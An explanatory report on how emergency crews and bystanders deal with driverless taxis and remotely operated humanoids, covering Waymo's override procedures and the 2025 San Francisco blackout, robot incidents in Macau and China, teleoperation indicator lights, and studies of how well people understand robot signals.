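Waymo (2024) publishes a guide for California's emergency crews on its Jaguar I-PACE taxis, with separate pages on preventing the car from driving itself, disabling the autonomous mode, turning the car off and towing it. San Francisco's fire department described its own practice in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed with a state regulator. Together with a police bulletin, they give this sequence:

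1. **Signal to the car.** Waymo designs its cars to recognise sirens and emergency lights and to yield. Firefighters at a scene first try to direct the car with hand signals.
2. **Contact the company.** If the car does not respond, they speak to a remote worker through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. According to the Culver City Police Department (2024), they can also phone the hotline or press any of the disengage buttons on the steering wheel, which starts a call. A caller on the hotline has to identify the car by its number plate or location.
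3. **Make sure it stays still.** A remote team confirms that the car will remain stopped, according to Waymo's guide for Texas.
4. **Get it moved.** The remote worker tries to reposition the car. If that fails, the firefighter asks for manual mode, waits for authorisation and drives the car out of the road.
5. **Wait for help on site.** If nobody at the scene can move it, Waymo can send a roadside team.

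The disengage button therefore works as a request for permission. This is a sensible precaution against theft, since anyone who got into an empty taxi could otherwise drive it away. But the manual override then depends on the same remote staff as the phone line and the voice link. If they are too busy to answer, a firefighter at the wheel cannot drive the taxi. AB 1777 requires companies to give crews "access" to the override in an emergency but does not specify whether a company may require a call first.

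Emergency crews need less help to keep a driverless car still than to move it. Waymo told crews to leave at least one door of its older taxi, the Chrysler Pacifica, open until they had disconnected the power or switched to manual mode, according to 9to5Google (2019). The Drive adds that the Pacifica would not drive itself with the parking brake on, the transmission in park or an airbag deployed. These measures require no permission and protect a firefighter working beside the car, but they do not move it out of the way.

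Waymo says it has given in-person training to more than 35,000 emergency staff at over 150 agencies. Trained crews don't have to search for the right button, but training doesn't shorten the time they spend on hold.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. The best figures come from the response that Waymo (2026) filed on 30 January 2026 with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services.

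Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the Commission's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, someone had to retrieve the car, at least 63 times according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

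The SFCTA also states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. It seems to have counted stops as cars, since Waymo runs only about 1,000 taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Even Waymo's count of 1,593 stops overstates the problem at dark traffic lights, because it includes cars caught in ordinary congestion.

Nobody outside the company and the regulator knows how long the stops lasted. Waymo treats its detailed stoppage reports as confidential and declined to tell city supervisors in March how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Some individual delays are on record, though. One public transport vehicle waited 41 minutes behind a stationary Waymo, and fire department records describe three emergencies that the cars affected:

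- At the burning substation, the first crew arrived at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo in the way. Firefighters had to move it so that other units could get in.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo on its route. City staff phoned the company at 5:28 to ask it to move the car, and at 5:55 they phoned again to ask when its team would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late.
- At a fire near Grant Avenue, the city told companies to avoid the area at 5:32 and again at 5:37. A Waymo still blocked one unit. A dispatcher called at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

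AB 1777 was not yet in force. Its time limits would have required Waymo to direct its cars away from the Grant Avenue fire by 5:34 and answer the dispatcher within 30 seconds, which might have cleared the street for that unit. In the ambulance case, the staff had already made their request at 5:28 and 27 minutes later were still asking when help would come, so a faster answer would have saved little of that time.

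Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The calls averaged five minutes, and one lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the city's emergency number was receiving about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day.

The city identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, but city records show at least four such incidents.

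The hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

Waymo cars have also obstructed crews outside California. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* links to a video of one blocking emergency vehicles during a deadly shooting at a Texas bar. Cars that pull aside as intended rarely make the news, so these incidents do not show how often the cars fail to yield.

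### Why the requests piled up

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits at the intersection for an answer. The company said its cars had passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55, but most of the incident reports came later, between 6 and 8 p.m.

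A simple calculation shows how quickly such a queue grows. If every car asks at the same moment and each request takes the same time, the last car gets its answer after:

time = cars × minutes per request / assistants

If each of 1,500 cars sends one request, and each request takes one of 70 assistants two minutes, handling them all takes 1,500 × 2 / 70, or about 43 minutes. The reported figure of 829 cars can replace the 1,500. The two minutes and the 70 assistants remain assumptions, because Waymo would not tell the supervisors how many remote staff it has for its fleet.

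| Cars asking at once | Minutes per request | Assistants | Last answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2 | 70 | 43 minutes |
| 829 | 2 | 70 | 24 minutes |
| 829 | 2 | 35 | 47 minutes |
| 829 | 0.5 | 70 | 6 minutes |

The third row assumes that half the assistants are busy with cars in other cities. Even 829 is too high for the number of cars in the area at any one moment, because it counts every car that entered over 11 hours.

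A steady stream of requests is closer to what happened. Seventy assistants who each take two minutes per request can answer 35 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, a car hardly has to wait. If demand rises by a third, to 40 a minute, the backlog grows by five cars a minute. After 55 minutes, the time from 5 p.m. until Waymo suspended its service, 275 cars are waiting and a car making a new request waits about eight minutes. The waiting cars also hold up other vehicles, which may lead to more requests.

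Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the staffing, but the software determined how many questions the cars sent to their assistants. Axios reports that mobile networks also failed, which could have cut some cars off from their assistants, although Waymo does not mention this as a cause in its filing.

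Driverless taxis are designed to treat standing still as the safe state. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Stopping is a good choice for one car that can't interpret a situation at a quiet junction, but dozens of cars stopping at once may keep an ambulance from reaching a patient, even if they avoid collisions.

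Waymo acknowledged at the March hearing that the surge also slowed the emergency hotline. The hotline received only 31 calls in five hours, or about one every ten minutes. If each call had needed five minutes of conversation, they would have taken about half of one person's time. Two or three people assigned only to the hotline could probably have met the 30-second limit, even when calls came close together. Moving the cars would have required more staff, or cars that needed remote help less often.

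### What the company and the regulators changed

A sudden rise in requests from Waymo's cars about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so that staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. Waymo told the supervisors that it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

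In January, Waymo told the Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that its proceeding needed to address. In March, it apologised to the city for the disruption. San Francisco wants the Commission and the DMV to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where cars stop and for how long. An earthquake could cut power and phone networks over a much larger area, and several companies may be running larger fleets by then.

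California had enacted the 30-second and two-minute limits 15 months before the power cut. The DMV's rules go somewhat further than the statute on staffing by requiring a company to describe how it decides how many remote assistants must be available, but they do not set a minimum number per car. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires companies to report quarterly on immobilised cars and to have a backup communications network for monitoring driverless ones.

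On the date the emergency duties took effect, police officers also gained the power to issue a notice of noncompliance to a company when they see its driverless car break a traffic rule. The notice states the alleged violation, the time, the place and the number plate. The officer must also confirm that the car was driving itself. California requires an indicator of this inside the cabin, where an officer across the street may not see it.

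The notice carries no fine. Critics cited by Land Line point out that AB 1777 does not specify what happens to a company that receives one or fails to pass it on. Koopman argued in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that even a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that what matters is what happens as a result.

The DMV can use a company's permit to reduce the number of cars, the area or the hours of operation, or to require a person in the car. It can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. These powers give it more influence over a large company than fines would. Permit restrictions are also a more likely remedy for a slow hotline than a notice, because a notice concerns a violation by a car, not a company's failure to answer the phone.

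AB 1777 also bars the DMV from renewing a permit, or approving an expansion of the conditions in which the cars may operate, unless the company certifies that it meets the emergency duties. Because permits for commercial service don't expire, this rule mainly affects companies that want to expand. The certification is the company's own statement, but cities can check it against their dispatch records, as San Francisco did when it added up its time on hold.

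### Traffic cones as an unofficial stop

In July 2023, activists from a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on the bonnets of stationary cars. A car would not drive on until someone removed the cone. The activists were protesting against plans to let Waymo and its then rival, Cruise, expand their paid services in the city.

The cone served the public as an emergency stop button does on a Japanese delivery robot. It was cheap, it needed no phone call or authorisation, and anyone could see why the car was standing still. Someone could also use a cone to keep a car from pulling away while a person lay in front of it. But it works only on a stopped car, so it could not prevent a collision.

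A taxi stopped in a traffic lane by a cone on its hood can also delay a bus or an ambulance, as the cars in the power cut did. If it then sends a request for remote help, that request joins the same queue as those from cars with more urgent problems.

Someone who wants to rob or harass a passenger can also use a cone to hold the taxi in place, and there is no driver to pull away. Waymo's advice for passengers in a car that cannot proceed suits a breakdown in traffic much better than an attack. The company advises them to stay seated with their seat belts on, although they may get out if they judge it best.

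AB 1777 gives bystanders no replacement for the cone. A person who sees a taxi blocking a fire engine has to phone the city, which phones the company. During the power cut, most of the 42 incidents reached the city through 311, its general information number, so a complaint could pass through two phone queues before it reached anyone able to move the car.

The voice link that the law now requires on each car could shorten this route. A bystander could use it to tell a remote worker that somebody is under the car. The worker could check the cameras before acting, so pranks would be less of a problem than with a cone or a button. The law requires companies to answer only emergency officials. If companies opened the link to everyone, they would need separate staff for public calls, or those calls would delay calls from firefighters.

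## Remotely driven humanoids: showing who is in control

A firefighter can speak to Waymo's staff through a car that is blocking the way, but a pedestrian who meets a remotely driven humanoid may not know that there is anyone to speak to. At about 9 p.m. on 5 March 2026, a woman in her seventies stopped to look at her phone in a narrow pedestrian lane in Macau, a Chinese city with its own legal system. When she turned round, a humanoid robot was standing behind her.

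Macau Daily Times' *Lawmakers seek tighter safety rules after humanoid robot startles pedestrian* reports that a humanoid robot's lights alarmed a woman. She felt unwell and went to hospital, although the robot had not touched her. She later went home and made no complaint. CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026) describes a video in which she shouts at the robot, asking why it is bothering her, while it waves its arms and a crowd watches.

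Two police officers then led the robot away. Lusa's *Macau* (2026) reports that they did this to prevent further incidents, but the police stressed that they "did not seize" it. Mok's *Robot ‘arrested’ after elderly woman startled and sent to hospital in Macau* reports that the police returned it to its operator, a local man in his fifties who was nearby. The officers told him to be more careful.

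Several outlets identify the robot as a G1 from the Chinese company Unitree. IBTimes UK's *Macau Police Detain Humanoid Robot After 'Harassing' 70-Year-Old Woman* (2026) gives the G1's height as 1.27 m and its weight as 35 kg, so it is about as tall as an eight-year-old.

### What the woman in Macau could not know

The woman could not tell whether a person was driving the robot. The police said the man was operating it. Its owner, an education centre that used the robot for advertising, told reporters that it combined programmed movement with remote control, that it could avoid obstacles and that staff supervised it. According to Arora (2026), the operator explained that the robot stayed where it was because it could not get past the woman when she stopped.

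It is unclear from these accounts whether the operator or the software stopped the robot behind her, or why it raised its arms when she shouted. The gesture may have been part of a stored programme and badly timed by chance. But if the operator chose it, he was responding to a frightened woman with a joke, and she had good reason to be angry with him.

She also had no way to pick him out. He was close enough for the police to hand the robot back to him, but other people were around, and the reports mention no badge or sign that identified him or the centre. She therefore complained to the robot. Once she knew whom to deal with, the centre's head was willing to take responsibility, and later went with her to hospital and took her home.

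She wanted the robot to leave, but a stop button would not have helped, because the robot was already standing still, waiting for her to move. If she had stepped aside, it would probably have walked on, but she had no reason to guess this.

The robot stopped for a person in its path, which was correct for avoiding a collision. A pedestrian stuck behind a stranger at night would also keep some distance and say "excuse me". The operator could have spoken up, or the robot could have stopped 3 m behind her and played a recorded request to pass.

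The centre had used the robot for promotions around Macau for six months, including at the Ruins of St Paul's, a famous tourist site, and this was the first time the police had become involved. The centre reported mostly positive reactions, but tourists who gather around a robot have chosen to be near it, and the centre would not necessarily hear from people who were frightened and walked away.

### The kick in Xinjiang

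On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial arts show in the Xinjiang region of north-western China. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* (2026) says the show was at an amusement park in the Urumqi Botanical Garden and the robot was probably a G1. The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026) reports that the boy doubled over in pain but was not seriously hurt, and that his mother complained that staff were slow to respond.

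Nobody has established whether someone was driving the robot. The Blaze infers that somebody probably was, because the robot slowly backed away after the kick. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) mentions "human handlers" but cites no evidence for them. The retreat could instead have been the next step in a stored routine, which an operator might have started with a single press before having no further part in the kick.

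The robot was performing close to children without clear barriers, according to the AI Incident Database. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that commentators called for buffer zones and that the boy's parents went to the police. The IEEE study group's example of a keep-clear circle, with a radius equal to the robot's height, would have kept the boy at least 1.27 m away. A kicking robot needs more room than that because it can step forward as it kicks.

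The kick came seven seconds into the routine, according to The Blaze. An attentive operator could have noticed in that time that the children were too close and ended the show. Refusing to start it would have been better still. Once the leg was moving, it was too late to intervene. If a kick takes 0.4 seconds to land and an operator needs 0.5 seconds to react, the kick lands before the operator can respond, even with no delay from the radio link. A barrier protects the child without anyone having to react.

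A more serious case followed in Xiangyang, Hubei province. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) reports that a Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a martial arts demonstration at a science museum, knocking out four of her teeth. Her family reached a settlement with the museum's operator. The AI-generated entry describes the robot's behaviour as "autonomous or semi-autonomous", so it is again unclear how the robot was controlled.

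Families at a show can see who is running it, and the parents in both cases had a venue to hold responsible. For them, distance from the robot mattered far more than knowing who controlled it. The woman in Macau suffered much less harm, but she met the robot on an ordinary street, with no venue to complain to.

### Why the control mode matters to a bystander

A humanoid may look the same whether software or a person is moving it, but a bystander should deal with it differently in each case:

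| What controls the robot | Who can answer a bystander | Who may be watching live | How the robot may behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own software | Nobody, unless the robot can call its operator | Perhaps nobody | Stops for people it detects, but may not understand a request |
| A stored routine | Whoever started it, if still there | Perhaps nobody | May carry on when someone steps close |
| An operator nearby | The operator, if the bystander can pick them out | The operator | Depends on the operator's attention and skill |
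| An operator elsewhere | The operator, if the robot has a microphone and loudspeaker | The operator, through the cameras | Can respond to unusual requests, but with a delay and a limited view |

The mode also affects how threatening a robot seems. A person can use a robot to follow somebody on purpose. The robot in Macau had apparently got stuck behind an obstacle, which is much less sinister, but both situations would look the same to someone facing the robot.

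A robot that steers itself may still use cameras to find its way, and its operator may store the pictures and look at them later. Bystanders therefore can't tell from a lamp that shows remote control whether the robot is recording. If a robot records whenever it moves, a recording lamp would always be on and people would soon ignore it. A lamp that comes on only when a person is looking through the cameras would be more useful.

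A hybrid robot like the one in Macau may also switch between software and a human operator several times in a minute. A printed label can only warn people that somebody may be driving, so the robot needs a signal that changes with the mode to show whether somebody is driving at that moment.

### The ear rings on 1X's NEO

Remote operators matter even more in a home, where they may see people's bedrooms and hear private conversations. The company 1X announced NEO, a home humanoid, at $20,000, with the first deliveries due in 2026. In 1X's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) explain that an owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through a chore it doesn't yet know. 1X lists two cameras and four microphones among the robot's parts.

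The launch statement does not mention any signal that an Expert is in control. An earlier announcement for the previous model, 1X's *Introducing NEO Gamma* (2025), presents "Emotive Ear Rings", lights on the sides of the head, as an aid to communication. The details on remote control come from other outlets, which do not quite agree:

- BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the ears turn blue when a remote operator has permission to take over.
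- Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes* cites 1X as saying that the rings light up when remote control is active.
- Humanoid Guide's *1X NEO* reports that the rings signal attention and battery state.
- designboom's *humanoid robot NEO gamma does house chores for home owners* reports that the earlier model's ears light up when it is listening to its owner.

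If the light shows that remote control is permitted, it may be on for an hour while nobody is connected. If it shows active control, it might not come on when an Expert is only watching. If the same rings also show listening and battery charge, people have to know the colour code to tell whether a stranger is connected or the battery is flat.

The light is mostly a reminder for the owner, who has other sources of information. AI News reports that the owner must consent each time an Expert connects, and BGR reports that owners schedule tasks in an app and can end them at any time.

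A visitor depends on the light much more than the owner does. The launch statement lists opening the door to guests among the robot's basic tasks. Suppose the owner has booked an Expert for 3 p.m. to fold laundry, and a friend arrives at 3.10. NEO opens the door with blue ears. The friend doesn't have the app, hasn't consented to anything and doesn't know what blue means. On an industrial machine, blue would mean that the operator needs to step in, so knowing that convention wouldn't help the friend.

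The owner can also drive NEO with a phone or a virtual reality headset, according to Humanoid Guide. A babysitter might well want to know whether a company employee or the parents are watching her through the robot, but nothing in these descriptions suggests that the light shows which. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the company's website and dealings such as payments and job applications, but doesn't mention the robot's cameras, remote operators or visitors to an owner's home.

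A visitor's wish to know who is driving a robot can conflict with the operator's privacy. An opinion piece in The Robot Report argues that 1X would need to disclose when its robots are under remote control while protecting the operators' anonymity. Both are possible if the robot gives the company's name and a session number, which the company can match to an employee if somebody complains. Visitors rarely need the operator's name, though they may want to speak to the operator.

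### What a control light has to achieve

A light works only if people notice it and understand it. If, hypothetically, six in ten visitors noticed NEO's ears and half of those guessed the meaning correctly, three in ten would know that somebody was watching. 1X's launch statement gives no real figures. People can notice a light without understanding it, as the woman in Macau did. The robot's lights frightened her, and she learned nothing from them about the man nearby.

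A fair test would show people a robot with the light on and with it off, and ask each time whether a person is watching. If 70 per cent answer yes when the light is on, and 70 per cent also answer yes when it is off, they have learned nothing from the light. The test should use people who have never seen the robot, because an owner who has read the instructions will do much better than a guest.

Once people learn that a blue light means a person is watching, they will take its absence to mean privacy. A broken lamp, a software fault or a scarf over the robot's head then falsely reassures them, which may be worse than having no lamp. The maker can reduce this risk by wiring the lamp so that the live video link cannot work without it. Clothing can still cover the lamp, so the robot should also announce a remote session aloud, which would also help blind visitors.

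Makers can use IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, to state how transparent a robot is to people like the friend at the door. Its levels run from 0 (none) to 5 and apply separately to users, to the general public and bystanders, and to specialist groups such as accident investigators. A robot that keeps good records but shows bystanders nothing may therefore reach a high level for investigators and stay at 0 for bystanders.

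This separation is the standard's main value here, because a maker cannot use a detailed owner's app to make up for leaving guests uninformed, and a city that licenses street robots could ask for a minimum level for bystanders. But the standard is about autonomous systems, so it fits poorly when a person drives the humanoid the whole time, although bystanders have at least as much reason to want information about such a robot.

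### Identity codes and China's draft ethics standard

Rules made in China will affect most humanoids now in use, since analysts cited by Lusa estimate that more than 85 per cent of the world's roughly 15,000 humanoids in 2025 were in China. On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed an ethics standard for humanoids, one of nine mandatory standards it plans for them. The public could comment from 3 to 9 December. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, reports that the manufacturers Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech are helping to draft the standard.

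The proposal is aimed at humanoids that work near people in childcare, elder care, homes or public services. Each would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that the authorities can trace an ethics incident to whoever is responsible. It would also have to identify itself as a robot for as long as it is switched on. In private settings, it would need informed consent and automatic safeguards for data. It is doubtful whether a robot used for advertising or as an amusement park clown provides a public service. A mainland standard would also not automatically apply in Macau.

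The requirement that a humanoid identify itself as a robot does little to show people whether it has a remote operator. The statement is still true when a person is driving, but listeners may conclude that no human is involved. The notice under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has a similar gap. A better announcement would add that a person is in control, and would change when that person disconnects.

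Stan does not describe the form of the identifier, which determines whether a passer-by could use it on the spot. A chip inside the body would be useful only to officials with a suitable reader. Anyone with a phone could scan a printed code, but only from close by. A common rule of thumb is that a phone can read a square code from about ten times the code's width. A 5 cm code on the chest of a G1 would work from about 50 cm, well within the distance at which the robot could fall on the person scanning it. To be legible from 1.27 m, the code would have to be about 13 cm wide, and the robot would need a second copy on its back.

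The woman in Macau already had her phone in her hand, but to reach the operator through a code on the robot, she would also have needed enough light, a working connection and the presence of mind to scan a machine that had just frightened her. The code would have had to lead to a public page with a telephone number, and somebody would have had to answer. If only the authorities can look up a robot's number, she would still have to call the police, as she would in Japan with a delivery robot's notification number. An American-style contact plate gives the operator's details without any of these steps.

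An identifier is more useful afterwards. If an operator in another city leaves the robot where it is, the police can use the identifier to find the responsible company, even if the robot has no logo. The identifier alone doesn't show who was driving at 9 p.m., or whether anyone was, so investigators also need a log of every change of control mode. Another of the nine planned standards covers data recording and could require such a log.

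Two weeks after the incident, Macau legislators Chao and Kou (2026) proposed in *Aproveitar as oportunidades de desenvolvimento da inteligência incorporada* that every humanoid in public areas be listed in a register that names a responsible person and be covered by compulsory liability insurance. Companies would also have to apply or give notice before a promotion, stating the time, route, safety measures and whether they will film. The legislators modelled this on the city's drone rules. They also asked for emergency braking and a ban on displays that frighten people.

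Advance notice might have helped the woman, if an official had asked why the robot needed to walk down a narrow lane after dark. Emergency braking would not have helped her. The police would have known from the register whom to call, but the legislators do not ask for the responsible person's name on the robot itself. They do call for better on-site management. In a street promotion, the simplest way to provide it is for the operator to walk beside the robot in a bright vest with the company's name, so that people can see whom to ask to move it.

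## A museum experiment on robot lights, gestures and speech

Researchers can test whether strangers understand the lights on a robot such as NEO. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) used a wheeled service robot to compare a strip of coloured lights with a small humanoid figure that gestured and spoke. They tested both in an online survey and then with visitors to the Deutsches Museum, a science museum in Munich. People understood the figure better than the lights, but they understood both much less well in the museum than in the online survey.

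### Five messages in two forms

The robot was an RB-Kairos, a mobile base with a built-in LED strip. For some of the trials, the experimenters mounted a NAO, a small humanoid robot, on top of it. The strip and the figure each gave the same five messages:

| Message | LED strip | Humanoid figure |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Green pulse | Sits down |
| Attention | White pulse, twice a second | Waves and says "Excuse me. I need assistance!" |
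| Turning left | Yellow light sweeping along the strip | Turns its head, points left and says "Turning left." |
| Error | Red pulse, once a second | Shakes its head, crosses its arms and says "Error, something went wrong" |
| Blocked path | Red pulse, once a second | Points at the obstacle and asks people to clear it |

The online results cover 97 people, who watched videos of 5 to 20 seconds and could replay them. In the museum, 139 visitors watched the robot live in groups of 5 to 30. An experimenter drove the robot with a handheld controller and triggered each message, but none of the five messages was designed to tell the audience that the robot was under remote control.

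After each message, participants chose one of six answers for what the robot had communicated: an attempt to get attention, normal operation, nothing, a turn, an error, or continued forward movement. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how difficult the message was to understand. Each person's legibility score is the proportion of their answers that were correct.

### What people understood

The average legibility score was 0.65 online and 0.35 in the museum, compared with 0.17 for random guessing among six answers. Scores fell more for the lights than for the figure, although people understood the green idle light about equally well in both settings.

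For individual messages, the published percentages appear to combine the two settings:

| Message | Answer chosen | Figure | Lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Tried to get attention | 85% | 39% |
| Turning | Announced a turn | 77% | 33% |
| Error | Reported an error | 91% | 77% |
| Blocked path | Reported an error | 54% with speech, 28% without | 77% |

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the averages. The figure's average score was 0.55, although at least 77 per cent of people understood its attention, turning and error messages. If all five messages counted equally, the other two would have averaged 0.11. Schreiter and colleagues chose the correct answers in advance but do not list them, so the scores are more useful for comparing the two settings than for estimating how many people would understand a given robot.

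People also seem to have judged their own understanding poorly. Their legibility score in the museum was about half the online score, but the score for ease fell only from 3.33 to 2.95. A company that only asks people whether its robot's lights are easy to understand could therefore miss a serious problem. *The Power of Color* (2018) describes an earlier study with a similar result, in which participants believed that every light animation made the robot a better partner, but only some helped them understand it.

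### Problems with the answer list

The spoken messages nearly gave away the answers. Someone who heard "Error, something went wrong" hardly had to interpret anything to choose "communicated that an error occurred" from the options. This is partly a fair result, because the main advantage of speech is that it can say exactly what is meant. But the test can't show how much the gestures added, except for the blocked path, where the experimenters also tried the figure without speech.

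The turning question did not ask which way the robot would turn, so a viewer who expected it to turn right could still choose "announced to turn" and be marked correct. A pedestrian has to know the direction to step out of the way. The yellow light may have been particularly confusing, because Schreiter and colleagues describe it as sweeping from left to right when the robot was about to turn left. Someone facing the robot might still expect the correct turn, since the robot's left is on the viewer's right, but a person walking behind it could easily expect a right turn.

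Even without the question of direction, the turning light did badly. If everyone who failed to understand it had guessed evenly among the six answers, the share who really understood would be:

understood = (share correct − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6) = (0.33 − 0.17) / 0.83 ≈ 0.2

Only about one viewer in five would have known that the robot was going to turn. This estimate is rough because people don't guess evenly.

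The blocked path is the weakest part of the experiment. The lights gave the same red pulse for "error" and "blocked", so nobody could have told the two apart from the lights alone, and the list of answers didn't include "blocked". The 77 per cent who chose "error" picked a reasonable option, but their choice doesn't show that they knew what the robot needed. The difference matters in a shop or a hospital corridor, where people should keep away from a faulty robot and call the operator, but can help a blocked one by moving the box in front of it.

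The figure's 54 per cent on this message may also understate how many people understood it. The figure asked people to clear the obstacle, and someone who understood every word might well have answered that it was trying to get attention. When the figure pointed without speaking, people sometimes took the gesture as a request for attention. Schreiter and colleagues take the result as a sign that lights help people recognise a state such as an error. But a fair test would need a separate light for "blocked" and a matching answer, or better still, a count of how many people moved the obstacle.

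The study's conclusion that lights are "equally effective" for simple, safety-critical states such as errors contradicts its own result. Of the people tested, 9 per cent misread the error message with the humanoid figure and 23 per cent with the lights, a statistically significant difference. A light strip may still be the better choice for many robots, because it is simpler than a talking humanoid and works in a noisy crowd, but a company that chooses one should expect more people to misunderstand it.

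### Why the museum scores were lower

Differences between the online and museum tests could explain the fall from 0.65 to 0.35, so it does not show that physical presence makes a robot harder to understand. The online viewers could replay a clip and always saw the robot from the camera's angle, while the museum visitors saw each message once, from wherever they were standing. The two groups were also different people. Schreiter and colleagues suggest noise, distractions and viewing angles as likely causes, but their experiment cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of having no replay.

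In other ways, the museum was an easy place to understand a robot. Room dividers and poster boards closed off the area, a sound marked the start and end of each message, and everyone knew the robot was about to communicate. A pedestrian carrying shopping and looking at her phone gets no such help, though she may have better clues from the situation, such as a kerb the robot obviously can't climb. The museum score therefore doesn't predict how well people would understand a robot on the street, but it is a good reason to distrust scores from videos.

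Schreiter and colleagues also measured only what people said the robot meant. Nobody had to step aside, help it or stop it. People can move too late even if they choose the right answer, or may avoid the robot despite choosing the wrong one.

### Red lights and a lift button at Carnegie Mellon

The Munich experiment took its light signals partly from *Enhancing human understanding of a mobile robot's state and actions* (Baraka, Rosenthal and Veloso, 2016), an online study of CoBot, a service robot that carries objects and escorts visitors at Carnegie Mellon University. *Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights* (Baraka and Veloso, 2018) describes where the colours came from. Baraka and Veloso asked 38 people with a background in robotics, design or engineering to choose a light for each of three situations. For a robot whose path was blocked, 53 per cent chose red and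 29 per cent orange. For a robot waiting for help, soft blue was the most popular choice, at 39 per cent.

Red therefore meant "something is in my way" on CoBot, whereas it means danger on an industrial machine. Baraka and Veloso's experts had also preferred a red and green progress bar for a robot escorting someone. When the robot went into service, people who associated red with a blocked path found the bar confusing, so Baraka and Veloso replaced the red part with dark blue. The Munich robot had a similar problem because it used one red pulse for both a fault and an obstacle.

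In an online test of CoBot's lights, 42 people watched nine videos and chose one of four answers to explain the robot's behaviour. Those who saw the lights on chose correctly 76 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for those who saw them off. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so people could work out some of the answers from the situation alone.

Baraka and Veloso then measured behaviour by putting CoBot in front of a lift with a message on its screen asking passers-by to press the button. Seventeen of 30 people helped when the light was on, compared with 7 of 30 when it was off. Much of the difference came from one of the three floors, where 7 of 10 people helped with the light on and 1 of 10 with it off. On the other two floors combined, 10 of 20 helped with the light on and 6 of 20 with it off.

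The screen already told people what to do, so the light only had to get their attention. Lights seem to be good at this, and it is much simpler than explaining a fault or a turn. But the people in this building were mostly computer science students and staff, who may be unusually willing to help a robot.

### Learning a turn signal by seeing it once

Car indicators are familiar, so they seem an obvious choice for a robot. Fernandez, John and colleagues (2018), in *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability*, tested one at the University of Texas at Austin by having people walk towards a robot in a corridor 1.85 m wide. The robot blinked a yellow light on one side when the person was 7 m away and changed lanes at 2.75 m. With the person walking at 1.4 m/s and the robot approaching at 0.75 m/s, people had about two seconds to notice and interpret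 the light before the robot changed lanes.

In a pilot study with 13 people, some thought the light showed where the robot would go, while others thought it showed where they should walk. These two interpretations lead people to opposite sides of the corridor, one of which is in the robot's path.

For the main experiment, Fernandez and colleagues divided 40 people into four groups of ten. Two groups first saw the robot change lanes at the far end of the corridor, well before they met it. The researchers counted a conflict whenever the person and the robot blocked each other or the person had to swerve at the last moment:

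| | No light | Blinking light |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 100% | 90% |
| One demonstration | 70% | 20% |

The light was almost useless until people had seen it in use, but a single demonstration without any explanation was enough to make it very useful. The researchers deliberately made conflicts likely by sending the robot to the side that most people choose, so the 90 per cent figure does not describe ordinary corridors. With ten people per group, the true conflict rate after a demonstration could be anywhere between about 3 and 56 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). The demonstration also made the robot's path curvier, which may have affected how people reacted.

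*It's your turn!* (2021) found a similar improvement in a virtual factory, where a robot arm signalled people to hand over an object. Between 20 and 40 per cent understood at once in the first round, and between 70 and 85 per cent in the second. Some of the improvement probably came from learning the task, because a group that received no signal did about as well as those who saw only a gesture or only a light. People who saw a gesture and a light together did noticeably better.

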